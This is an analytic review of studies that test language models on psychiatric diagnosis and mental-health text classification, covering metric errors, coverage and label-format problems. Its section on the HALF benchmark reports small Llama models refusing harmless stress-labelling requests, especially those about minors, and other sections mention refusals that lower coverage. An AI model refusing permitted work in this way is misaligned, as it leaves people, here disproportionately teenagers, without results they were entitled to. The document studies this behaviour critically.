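*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the notes that psychiatrists wrote when they admitted patients to hospital. These notes gave the models far more diagnostic information than the stories about everyday life used in the interview study. The best model, GPT-4.0, named the exact diagnosis for 71.7% of 9,923 patients. Its weighted F1 was 0.881, but the paper reports a macro-F1 of only 0.655. Sun and colleagues attribute the low macro-F1 to a diagnostic group with eight patients, but that group contributes too little to the average to explain it.

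The records came from six psychiatric centres in China and covered July 2017 to July 2024. The researchers started with 12,819 records and excluded 2,896, more than a fifth, because the record was incomplete or the diagnosis unclear. A model would probably do worse on patients whose doctors were unsure of the diagnosis, so excluding them likely raised the scores somewhat.

For each remaining patient, the models received the sex, age, main complaint, history of the illness, and the psychiatrist's findings on matters such as mood, thinking and insight. The researchers deleted the name of the admission diagnosis and left the rest of the text unchanged. The prompt was one Chinese sentence asking for the most likely diagnosis, with no list of options and no request to reason first. In a side test on 200 records, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of exact matches by only two or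 three percentage points, or four to six patients.

In January 2025, the team queried OpenAI's GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The models ran on outside servers, so the notes had to leave the hospitals. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then checked 500 records by hand and found 7 with details that might still identify someone. If the rate was the same in the other 9,423 records, about 130 of them were sent with such details.

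### Exact and partly correct answers

The reference diagnosis was the discharge diagnosis, confirmed by a senior physician. Pairs of psychiatrists scored each answer without knowing which model had written it. An exact ICD-10 match earned 2 points, a near miss 1 and a wrong answer 0. Near misses included "schizophrenia" for schizotypal disorder, "mood disorder" for a manic episode, and "anxiety disorder" for generalized anxiety disorder. The raters agreed well (kappa = 0.82).

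| Model | Exact | Partly correct | Wrong | Exact or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 71.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 69.3% | 17.8% | 12.9% | 87.1% |

Strict scoring accepts only exact matches, while lenient scoring also accepts partly correct answers. Lenient scores are 16 to 18 percentage points higher, a difference several times the gap between the best and worst models.

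The abstract gives GPT-4.0's strict accuracy (71.7%) next to its lenient weighted F1 (0.881), which makes the two easy to misread as measures of the same answers under the same rule. Recall shows how much the rule contributes. If each class's recall counts in proportion to its size, the class sizes cancel and the average equals accuracy:

weighted recall = sum of (class size / all cases) × (TP / class size) = sum of TP / all cases

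GPT-4.0's weighted recall therefore falls from 0.882 under lenient scoring to 0.717 under strict scoring. The paper's table of precision, recall and F1 uses lenient scoring throughout.

Lenient scoring is reasonable if the answer only decides which clinic sees the patient, but too generous if it guides treatment, because a doctor can't tell from "mood disorder" whether the patient has depression or mania. Lenient scoring also hides confusion between similar disorders. Even so, all three models did much better than a trivial rule of answering "mood disorder" for everyone, which would earn at least partial credit for 36.7% of patients.

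### What the notes give away

Much of the improvement over the interview study is probably because psychiatrists wrote the records. A psychiatrist who writes that a patient hears voices and lacks insight has already asked the right questions and picked out the symptoms, so the model only has to match those findings to a diagnosis.

Some notes also contain stronger clues, because Sun and colleagues left drug names in the text. They single out lithium, which doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder, and clozapine, which they prescribe mainly for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't helped. A model given a note with the phrase "has taken clozapine for six years" can answer "schizophrenia" without using any of the symptoms. The researchers found no consistent giveaway phrases in a subset of right and wrong answers and concluded that the effect was probably limited, but they didn't measure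 it.

They could have done so by replacing every drug name with "a medicine" and running the same notes again. In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 981 artificial counselling dialogues based on notes about 224 students. They masked disease names, severity terms and other diagnostic wording, then compared how well classifiers predicted the students' problems. The main score, which summarises precision across levels of recall, changed by at most 0.005. That result is weak evidence about hospital notes, where the clues are different and patients have often had years of treatment.

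A program that assigns billing codes to finished records can fairly use drug names as clues to the diagnosis. But someone seeking help for the first time has no psychiatric prescriptions, so a score that depends on them would not apply to triage.

The study also doesn't compare the models with humans. The models were given only the psychiatrist's admission notes, while the reference diagnosis was made at the end of the stay, after more observation. Some diagnoses will have changed in between for good reasons, so 100% was not achievable. The researchers deleted the admitting psychiatrists' diagnoses from the notes, but these would have been a natural benchmark. GPT-4.0's 71.7% would be impressive if the admission diagnoses matched the discharge diagnoses 70% of the time, but poor if they matched 95% of the time.

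Figures from other studies can't fill this gap. Otsuka, Kawanishi and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing psychiatric disorders from history of present illness*, tested a BERT-based model on a similar task. Sun and colleagues quote its accuracy as 74.3%, against 71.5% for psychiatrists with intermediate experience. The psychiatrists' figure is almost the same as GPT-4.0's, but it comes from different patients and a different test.

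### Large groups, small groups and adolescents

The ICD-10 divides mental disorders into ten broad groups, and the study's patients were spread very unevenly across them. The table lists the groups by size. All scores use the lenient rule except those in the exact-match column.

| Diagnostic group | Patients | GPT-4.0 exact | GPT-4.0 recall | GPT-4.0 precision | GPT-4.0 F1 | GPT-3.5 F1 | GLM-4-Plus F1 |
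|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 3,646 (36.7%) | 75.1% | 0.906 | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 (24.9%) | 77.2% | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 1,991 (20.1%) | 67.6% | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| Behavioural and emotional disorders beginning in childhood | 635 (6.4%) | 44.9% | 0.592 | 0.962 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.720 |
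| Organic disorders, such as dementia | 597 (6.0%) | 66.0% | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| Substance use disorders | 243 (2.4%) | 85.6% | 0.947 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Intellectual disability | 177 (1.8%) | 69.5% | 0.819 | 0.973 | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.864 |
| Personality disorders | 86 (0.9%) | 68.6% | 0.721 | 0.554 | 0.626 | 0.388 | 0.529 |
| Eating disorders and similar | 70 (0.7%) | 68.6% | 0.714 | 0.549 | 0.621 | 0.550 | 0.685 |
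| Developmental disorders, such as autism | 8 (0.1%) | 100% | 1.000 | 0.308 | 0.471 | 0.269 | 0.571 |

GPT-4.0's weighted F1 is high because it did well on each of the three largest groups, which contain 82% of the patients. The three smallest groups contain under 2% of the patients but account for three of the ten scores in a macro average. If GPT-4.0 had scored zero on all three, its weighted F1 would have dropped only from 0.881 to about 0.87.

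The most serious weakness is in disorders that begin in childhood, including ADHD. GPT-4.0 was nearly always right when it gave such a diagnosis (precision 0.962), but it missed about four in ten of the patients who had one. The other two models did no better. GLM-4-Plus has a published recall of 0.960 for this group, but that conflicts with the paper's accuracy table, where the model got at least partial credit for only 57% of these patients. Its published precision is 0.576, so the precision and recall figures were probably swapped, which would not affect F1.

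GPT-3.5 also did badly on personality disorders. It gave the exact diagnosis for 20 of 86 patients and a wrong one for 55, often a mood disorder.

All three models were least accurate for adolescents. GPT-4.0 named the exact diagnosis for 61.0% of patients aged 17 or under, 70.0% aged 18 to 35, 74.7% aged 36 to 59 and 78.9% aged 60 or over. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have steadier symptoms, longer histories and more complete records. Longer histories are also more likely to mention drugs, so some of the trend may come from the clues discussed above.

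The mix of disorders could matter even more. If all 635 patients with childhood-onset disorders were under 18, GPT-4.0 was right about 863 of the 1,246 other adolescents, or 69.3%, almost the same as its 70.0% for young adults. For GPT-3.5 the same calculation gives 65.8% against 66.4%. GLM-4-Plus would still do worse on the adolescents, at 58.4% against 67.0%. The paper doesn't break down diagnoses by age, and some of the 635 were probably adults, so these figures show the most that the mix could explain.

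The study counted only each patient's main discharge diagnosis as correct. If someone had depression as the main diagnosis and alcohol dependence as a secondary one, a model that named alcohol dependence was marked wrong. This rule also affects the score for developmental disorders. GPT-4.0 identified all eight patients with these disorders but wrongly added 18 others, most of whom had a childhood-onset disorder such as ADHD as their main diagnosis. Autism and ADHD often occur together, so a few of the 18 may have had both.

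### Macro averages that don't match their own table

The paper reports macro-F1 scores of 0.655 for GPT-4.0, 0.410 for GPT-3.5 and 0.712 for GLM-4-Plus. It describes the group of eight patients as a source of instability and also reports the scores without it, which are 0.821, 0.745 and 0.806 respectively. Going by these figures, including the group lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than 0.33.

A low score on developmental disorders alone can't explain the low macro averages. Even if GPT-3.5 had scored zero on that group, its average over the ten groups would still have been 0.670. The corresponding minimum is 0.739 for GPT-4.0 and 0.726 for GLM-4-Plus, and all three reported averages are below these minimums.

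| | GPT-4.0 | GPT-3.5 | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported macro-F1 | 0.655 | 0.410 | 0.712 |
| Sum of the ten published F1 scores | 7.864 | 6.973 | 7.829 |
| Sum divided by 10 | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.783 |
| Divisor that gives the reported figure | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Reported macro-F1 without developmental disorders | 0.821 | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Sum of the other nine scores divided by 9 | 0.821 | 0.745 | 0.806 |

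The averages without developmental disorders are correct. Dividing the sums by 12, 17 and 11 instead of 10 reproduces the other reported averages. The same divisors reproduce each model's reported macro precision and macro recall, so nine figures match to three decimal places. The alternative formula described in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* would give GPT-4.0 about 0.81, which doesn't match the reported average.

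The likely cause is a default setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. According to the documentation, its *f1_score* function averages over every label that appears in either the reference diagnoses or the model's answers. Suppose a model answers "epilepsy" for one patient. The ICD-10 lists epilepsy under neurology, so the answer falls outside the ten psychiatric groups and becomes an eleventh class. No patient has that reference diagnosis, so the class gets an F1 of 0, which lowers the macro average. The extra class doesn't affect weighted F1, because each class is weighted by its number of true cases, which here is zero.

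On this reading, GPT-4.0's answers contained two labels from outside the ten groups, GPT-3.5's contained seven, and GLM-4-Plus's contained one. Each different outside label creates one extra class, whether a model answers "epilepsy" once or a hundred times, and the penalty depends on the number of extra classes. Seven stray answers out of 9,923 could therefore have lowered GPT-3.5's macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.41, while reducing its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

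This explanation is an inference. Sun and colleagues don't mention extra classes in their averages, and they name SPSS as their statistics software. They report sorting diagnoses into 11 categories, including "other related codes", but all 9,923 patients belong to the ten groups above. An empty eleventh category would explain GLM-4-Plus's divisor of 11, but not the divisors of 12 and 17.

In another test on clinical notes, invented labels demonstrably lowered the macro average. *Bridging the Domain Divide* (Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton, 2026) tested open-weight models on labelling each line of a hospital note with its section, such as "allergies" or "family history". Llama 3.3-70B used labels that weren't on the list for 3.5% of lines, and its macro-F1 was 0.23. When GPT-4o replaced each invented label with the closest valid one, macro-F1 rose to 0.48 and weighted F1 stayed at 0.64. The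 list had 51 labels and the model had invented 57 more, each with an F1 of zero, so averaging over 108 labels instead of 51 is enough to lower macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.23.

For the Chinese records, correcting the divisor changes the order of the models. GLM-4-Plus leads GPT-4.0 by nearly six points in the published averages, but GPT-4.0 leads by 0.3 points in the recalculated ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. GLM-4-Plus's published recall for developmental disorders implies that it identified four of the eight patients, but the accuracy table lists six. If it identified six, with the same two false positives, its average would be 0.80 and it would lead again.

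### How to read a low macro-F1

A low macro-F1 may reflect real failure on rare disorders, chance results in very small groups, or an averaging mistake. The mistake is the easiest to detect, because readers can average the published F1 scores for the listed classes and compare the result with the reported macro-F1. They can't do this if a paper publishes only the average. Researchers can prevent this mistake by giving the software a fixed list of classes. An answer outside the list then still counts as a missed case of the patient's true disorder, but it no longer creates an extra class.

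Reporting unusable answers separately also helps. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) gives the share of outputs from which its program couldn't extract a label, and calculates F1 both with and without them. The paper notes that excluding these outputs introduces its own bias, because they may be more common for some classes than for others.

A low score is more likely to be due to chance when it is based on few patients. GPT-4.0's recall of 0.592 for childhood-onset disorders is based on 635 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.63. All three models had the same weakness, so this is a real failure. GPT-3.5's recall of 0.372 for personality disorders is less precise because it is based on only 86 patients, but its interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.48 is still clearly below GPT-4.0's recall of 0.721 on the same patients.

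The score for developmental disorders mostly reflects the small number of cases. GPT-4.0 wrongly flagged only 18 of the 9,915 patients without such a disorder, a specificity of 99.8%, but its precision was just 0.308 because there were only eight true cases. A single patient can also shift the macro average. If GLM-4-Plus had found five of the eight cases instead of four, its macro-F1 would have risen by a full point, whereas finding one more patient with a mood disorder would have made no visible difference.

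A score of zero is also stronger evidence of failure when it is based on more examples. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an encoder to assign 85 codes to Spanish diagnostic descriptions. Its macro-F1 was 0.804, but it never correctly predicted four of the codes, which had 1, 2, 10 and 55 examples. For the code with 1 example, the true recall could still be as high as 0.95. For the code with 10, it could be about 0.26, and for the code with 55, it is very unlikely to exceed 0.05. The code with 55 examples was severe depression with psychotic symptoms, so this failure is clinically serious as well as well established. The macro average gives it the same weight as the zero based on one example.

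## Posts in ten categories: refusals and answers outside the label list

In *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-OSS 120B sort social media posts into ten categories. About 31.6% of the model's answers matched no valid label, and the researchers left them out of its score. Answers outside the ten diagnostic groups were far less common among the hospital records, but even those few were probably enough to distort a macro average.

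Four of the categories are kinds of cyberbullying. The others are anxiety, bipolar disorder, personality disorder, stress, suicide and "non-suicide". The posts came from public datasets, and many of the labels show only which forum a post appeared in. Only 155 of the 6,000 test posts are labeled with a psychiatric disorder.

The researchers trained several classifiers on about 24,000 posts from the same sources. The best was MentalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text from mental health forums on Reddit. The table gives F1 scores for the four fine-tuned encoders and for a simple classifier based on weighted word counts.

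| Category | Test posts | MentalBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | ModernBERT | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 2,557 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Non-suicide | 2,549 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Bullying about age | 175 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Bullying about religion | 175 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Bullying about ethnicity | 172 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
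| Bullying about gender | 167 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Anxiety | 80 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Bipolar disorder | 55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Stress | 50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Personality disorder | 20 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| **Macro-F1** | | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

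GPT-OSS has no column because the paper doesn't report its accuracy, macro-F1 or score for any category. The abstract says only that MentalBERT surpassed it.

### What the exclusion does to the score

GPT-OSS gave a usable answer for 68.4% of posts. If the rest count as errors, its overall accuracy is 0.684 times its accuracy on the posts it answered usably. Matching MentalBERT's 0.92 on those posts would give an overall accuracy of 0.63, and GPT-OSS presumably did worse than that. Even perfect accuracy on them would give only 0.684, about the same as the weakest trained classifier in the study (0.68) and well below the result from word counts.

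MentalBERT was scored on every test post, while GPT-OSS was scored only on the 68.4% for which it gave a usable answer. If those posts were easier, *a* overstates GPT-OSS's performance. A fairer comparison would also score MentalBERT on just those posts.

Ajayi and colleagues don't say which categories the lost answers came from. If GPT-OSS received the whole test set, it lost about 1,896 answers. The eight smaller categories contain only 894 posts in total, so at least 1,000 of the lost answers must have been for posts labelled suicide or non-suicide.

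How the losses fall across categories makes little difference to accuracy but a great deal to macro-F1. Suppose that every usable answer was correct, and count each lost answer as a missed case:

| Where the 1,896 lost answers fall | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Suicidal posts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all ten categories | 0.68 | 0.81 | 68% |
| All among suicidal posts | 0.68 | 0.94 | 26% |
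| All 894 posts in the smaller categories, the rest among non-suicidal posts | 0.68 | 0.18 | 100% |

Excluding the lost answers would give an accuracy of 1 in all three cases. Macro-F1 falls most when all the answers for small categories are lost. Suicide is the largest category in this test set, so a model could miss three quarters of the suicidal posts and still have a macro-F1 of 0.94.

Suicidal messages would be much rarer at an ordinary clinic. If 60 of 6,000 messages were suicidal, and a model refused to label those 60 but labeled the rest correctly, its accuracy would drop by one percentage point and its macro-F1 over ten categories by ten points.

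### Labels that don't fit the posts

Some of GPT-OSS's lost answers may have been sensible. The list has no label for depression and no "none of these" option, so "depression" is an out-of-list answer even for a post that is sad but not suicidal. One of the paper's example posts asks whether anyone else writes stories, and its correct label is "not suicidal". Few readers would think of that label unprompted, yet 42% of the test posts have it.

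An answer can also be too specific. The most characteristic words in the personality disorder posts include "avpd", short for avoidant personality disorder. If a model names that disorder, its answer is more precise than the label requires, but a program that accepts only exact matches would discard it.

Other posts fit two labels. In one example, a post labelled bipolar disorder describes the writer's wish to die. MentalBERT classified it as "suicidal" with a confidence of 1.000, which counted as an error. A model that writes free text could name both labels, and the result would then depend on whether the program takes the first label, takes the last or rejects the answer. Ajayi and colleagues don't publish their matching rules, so it is unclear how much of the 31.6% came from any of these problems.

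### Refusals that depend on the person's age

Training models to decline dangerous requests can also make them refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found this in a benchmark that tests whether models treat demographic groups differently. In one task, eight models read short messages and marked which kinds of everyday stress each one mentioned. The researchers removed clues to the writer's identity, then made 18 versions of each message by describing the writer as male or female; Western, Arab or Asian; and a minor, an adult or a senior.

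Llama-3.2-3B refused over 6,200 of these prompts and Llama-3.1-8B over 9,900. The refusal rates can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many messages it used. With 1,000 messages, there would be 18,000 prompts, and the rates would be about 34% and 55%. With 5,000 messages, they would be about 7% and 11%.

The F1 scores are more informative, and both models scored about 60 out of 100 when the prompt gave no demographic details, close to the much larger API models. The table shows how far each score fell when the prompt gave the writer's age group.

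| Model | F1 without details | Minor | Adult | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | −35.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | −34.7 | −6.5 | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.3 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If a refusal loses the correct labels and changes nothing else, a fall from 60 to 25 means that the Llama models refused roughly three quarters of the prompts about minors. Both are small models from 2024, and none of the API models had nearly as large a drop.

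In the benchmark's film recommendation task, Llama-3.2-3B also refused over 2,200 requests, 99.4% of which involved minors, so the word "minor" was often enough to make this model refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 31 film requests, which suggests that the mental health setting mattered more for that model. But the setting can't be the whole explanation, because on another mental health task, which asked for the cause of someone's problem as a single digit, mentioning a minor slightly raised both models' scores. Small differences in what the prompt asks for can apparently determine whether a model refuses.

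Mekky and colleagues attribute the low scores to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but they add that refusing some groups more often is itself a form of discrimination. A service that used either model would have produced far fewer results for teenagers than for adults.

The benchmark also handles unusable answers in two ways. Refusals on the stress task count against the model. On a legal task, where models often named articles of law that weren't on the list, the researchers excluded the invalid answers. Both tasks contribute to the same overall score.

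### Answers that a program can't read

Sometimes the only problem with a model's answers is their format. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) asked three models to decide whether posts showed signs of depression and to explain which of 12 symptoms were present. Clinicians had marked the symptoms in all 1,017 posts. The researchers dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from the zero-shot comparison because its answers kept departing from the expected format, even after they tried several prompts.

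The published zero-shot prompt lists the symptoms, gives the post and ends with the word "Explanation:". It doesn't specify a format. When the researchers added definitions and four worked examples, Gemini had the highest overall score, 0.717, against 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.670 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises symptoms, although the paper reports that it also sometimes misunderstood the zero-shot task.

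Even the other models departed from the list in the published answers. Claude 3.7 gave one symptom as "Difficulty Functioning", which isn't among the 12. The nearest option, "Difficulty Concentrating or Making Decisions", is narrower. When given worked examples, Gemini combined two symptoms under one heading, "Fatigue or Loss of Energy / Psychomotor Retardation". The researchers used keyword matching to convert such wording to symptom labels, so the scores partly depend on the keywords they chose.

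### Remedies and the errors they bring

The most direct remedy is for software to block every token that doesn't continue one of the allowed labels, so the model can't answer outside the list. This completely solves the formatting problem, but a model that would have refused or answered "depression" now has to pick one of the listed labels, and that forced guess looks the same as a confident answer.

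Such guesses could reduce precision most for rare categories. If GPT-OSS's 1,896 lost answers were replaced by guesses spread evenly across the ten labels, about 190 more posts would be labelled "personality disorder". The test set has only 20 true cases, so precision for that category could hardly exceed 0.10. Real guesses would be less even, but if a model favoured one label, precision would fall mainly for that label.

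Mapping synonyms to the listed labels keeps the model's own answer. In the test on sections of hospital notes described earlier, this step doubled macro-F1. It works well for "avoidant personality disorder", which belongs under "personality disorder", but no mapping can correctly place "depression" on a list that lacks that label. Crude rules can also reverse an answer. For example, a program that searches for "suicidal" will also match "not suicidal". Researchers should set the rules before they see the scores, or they may accept doubtful matches that happen to be correct.

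A "cannot tell" option means the model does not have to guess. But the model may use it for every difficult post, which raises its accuracy on the remaining posts without making it better at classification. Someone also has to read the posts it sets aside, because a service that treats "cannot tell" as "no concern" would miss any cases among them.

Retrying works for occasional formatting errors, provided the model's output varies between attempts, but it can distort the result when the model refuses. Suppose that in ten attempts at the same post, a model would refuse six times, answer "stress" three times and answer "suicide" once. A program that retries until it gets a valid label will record "stress" three times out of four. If the model refuses mainly when it detects suicidal content, retrying favours the attempts in which it failed to detect that content.

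Worked examples solved Gemini's format problem, but they make the prompt no longer zero-shot and can affect more than the format of the answers. For GPT-4.1, they raised the F1 for symptoms from 0.546 to 0.587 but lowered the share of clinician-marked phrases it found from 0.618 to 0.578. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest that the examples narrowed the model's focus.

### Reporting coverage

Every score for a model that writes free text needs its coverage beside it:

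coverage = texts with a usable answer / all texts given to the model

Accuracy on all the texts can be bounded using coverage *c* and accuracy *a* on the answered texts. It ranges from *c* × *a*, if every missing answer would have been wrong, to *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*), if every one would have been right. For GPT-OSS, with a coverage of 0.684 and an assumed *a* of 0.92, the range is 0.63 to 0.95, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst trained classifiers in the study.

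The lower figure is the right one for a service that takes no action when the model gives no label. If staff instead read every unlabeled post, the model's errors are limited to the posts it labeled, but staff have to read almost a third of all posts.

Coverage should also be reported by category, because the same overall figure could mean that a model found all the suicidal posts or only a quarter of them. If refusals were counted separately from unreadable answers and unlisted labels, developers would know whether to change the model, the program or the list. Where the data include patient groups, coverage should be reported for each group as well. Averaging over all 18 versions of the stress messages would make the Llama models' refusals look like a general weakness, when most of the lost coverage involved minors.

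## MentalDx Bench: the right diagnostic group and the wrong disorder

In MentalDx Bench, a test of psychiatric diagnosis published in February 2026, models often chose the right diagnostic group but the wrong disorder within it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max named the right group for 83.15% of patients but the right disorder for only 52.67%. Refusals and unreadable labels caused few of the errors.

### The records and the scores

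*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalDx Bench, a benchmark built from 712 anonymised patient records from partner medical centres. Each record contains the main complaint, the patient's history and family history, examination findings and test results. Twelve psychiatrists labelled the records using ICD-11, and the labels cover 76 disorders in 16 diagnostic groups.

Two senior psychiatrists labelled each record independently and agreed with a kappa above 0.8. The team settled disagreements in meetings. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed far less, but they interviewed patients separately, while these psychiatrists read the same record. The researchers had also removed patients with several disorders, unclear diagnoses or incomplete assessments, which made the task easier for both psychiatrists and models.

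The benchmark has three scores:

- group accuracy = records with the right group / all records
- disorder accuracy = records with the right disorder / all records
- joint accuracy = records with both right / all records

Each disorder belongs to exactly one group, so the last two scores should be identical. They differ because the models output the group and the disorder separately, and the two sometimes conflict. Qwen3-32B named the right disorder for 221 patients but put 34 of them in the wrong group. Looking up the group from the disorder would have avoided those 34 errors.

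The paper gives conflicting accounts of the prompt. According to the main text, the model picks one group and one disorder from a list. The published prompts instead let the model pick several groups, then have it answer yes or no for each disorder, using criteria supplied in the prompt. The paper doesn't explain how several "yes" answers would become one diagnosis.

### Results for 18 models

The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often a model that chose the right diagnostic group also chose the right disorder.

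| Model | Kind | Group | Disorder | Joint | Disorder right, given the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 80.76% | 59.69% | 58.15% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 78.37% | 55.20% | 54.49% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | general | 81.18% | 54.49% | 53.79% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Max | general | 83.15% | 52.67% | 52.11% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general | 75.84% | 52.53% | 50.00% | 66% |
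| QwQ-32B | general | 76.26% | 47.89% | 46.63% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | general | 74.30% | 45.65% | 43.96% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | general | 75.70% | 45.08% | 43.40% | 57% |
| Baichuan-M2 | medical | 64.61% | 44.38% | 41.71% | 65% |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 66.99% | 42.84% | 39.89% | 60% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | medical | 74.02% | 39.75% | 36.94% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general | 70.65% | 35.53% | 33.15% | 47% |
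| Qwen2.5 72B | general | 70.51% | 33.57% | 29.78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | general | 58.71% | 31.04% | 26.26% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | general | 61.66% | 29.92% | 24.72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general | 47.47% | 14.75% | 10.96% | 23% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | medical | 43.26% | 11.24% | 8.01% | 19% |
| ClinicalGPT-R1 | medical | 36.10% | 10.53% | 6.46% | 18% |

The newest of these models, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

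Accuracy was bound to be lower for disorders than for groups, because there are 76 disorders and only 16 groups. With about five disorders per group, a random guess within the right group would be correct about one time in five. When they had identified the right group, the best models did much better than that, but the weakest three did no better than guessing.

The published percentages also imply that each group contains between 4 and 97 records. DeepSeek-R1 named the right disorder for 33 of the 35 patients with eating disorders, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 35 of the 40 with obsessive–compulsive and related disorders. But no model did so for more than 44 of the 97 patients with mood disorders or 29 of the 64 with psychotic disorders. Eating disorders differ from one another mainly in what the patient does, such as purging after a binge. Several of the seven mood disorders on the list can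 look identical on the day of admission, and clinicians can tell them apart only by their duration or the patient's earlier episodes.

The paper's introduction gives bodily distress disorder, in which people are excessively preoccupied with physical symptoms, as an example of failure to identify the specific disorder. But it is the only disorder from its group on the list, so a model that chose the right group would have only one diagnosis to pick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named it for only 3 of 20 patients, so its errors were mostly failures to recognise the group. The same applies to personality disorder, where the best model got 5 of 13 patients right.

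### Medical training helped some models and hurt others

ClinicalGPT-R1, a version of Qwen2.5 7B with further medical training, chose the right diagnostic group for 36.10% of patients, compared with 47.47% for Qwen2.5 7B itself, a difference of 81 patients. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, built on the same base, also scored below Qwen2.5 7B. The result reversed at the larger size, where HuatuoGPT-o1 72B named the right disorder for 39.75% of patients and its base, Qwen2.5 72B, did so for 33.57%.

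Sun, Yang and colleagues attribute the medical models' weak performance to gaps in their training. The extra training may also have made small models worse at following instructions. The scoring program accepted only exact label names, and the paper doesn't report how many of each model's answers it rejected for this reason.

The researchers list the two GPT-OSS models as medical, but OpenAI released them as general models. Without them, the best medical model on disorders is Baichuan-M2, 15 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *MENTALBENCH* (2026), which tested models on artificial cases, the specialised model MentaLLaMA also scored well below newer general models. MentaLLaMA is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on social media posts about mental health, and both its old base model and the kind of text it learned from could explain the low score.

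Training on the diagnostic task itself worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 14,000 other patient records, which raised its disorder accuracy from 14.75% to 67.56%. They called the resulting model MentalSeek-Dx. Because the other models weren't trained for this task, the result doesn't show that a small model is better at zero-shot diagnosis.

### The explanation and the published examples

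To find out why the models failed, the researchers sampled 20 wrong answers from each of the 18 models. Twelve psychiatrists each classified 30 of these 360 errors. In 25% of them, the model had identified the symptoms but drawn the wrong conclusion. In 22%, it had listed possible diagnoses without the correct one, and in 21% it had overlooked symptoms. Typing errors accounted for 7% and refusals for 4%.

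Sun, Yang and colleagues conclude that models go straight from symptom keywords to a diagnosis. Psychiatrists list the possible disorders and use the criteria to exclude them one by one. But the published list of error types has no category for a record that lacks the information needed to settle the diagnosis, or for a doubtful reference diagnosis. A psychiatrist who suspected either problem could only have chosen "other".

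Both problems appear in the paper's examples. One patient is a 39-year-old woman with six days of low mood and poor sleep. According to her record, this is her fourth hospital stay and relatives have had depression or bipolar disorder. The reference diagnosis is recurrent depressive disorder.

HuatuoGPT-o1 72B answered "bipolar type II disorder" because the patient "may have experienced hypomania in the past". The record contains no sign of hypomania, a milder form of mania, so the criticism that the model relied on speculation is fair. GPT-OSS 120B diagnosed a single depressive episode. The researchers object that it ignored several earlier hospital stays for depression, but the record doesn't give the reason for those stays. Six days is also shorter than the two weeks that ICD-11 requires for a depressive episode. A careful reader might suspect recurrent depression because this was the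 fourth admission but couldn't establish it from the record, and the treating doctors probably knew more about her than they wrote down.

The published output for GPT-OSS is also inconsistent. Its reasoning ends with a diagnosis of a single depressive episode, but its final answer is "bipolar type II disorder", with exactly the same list of candidates as HuatuoGPT's answer. Either the model contradicted itself or someone pasted the wrong answer into the figure.

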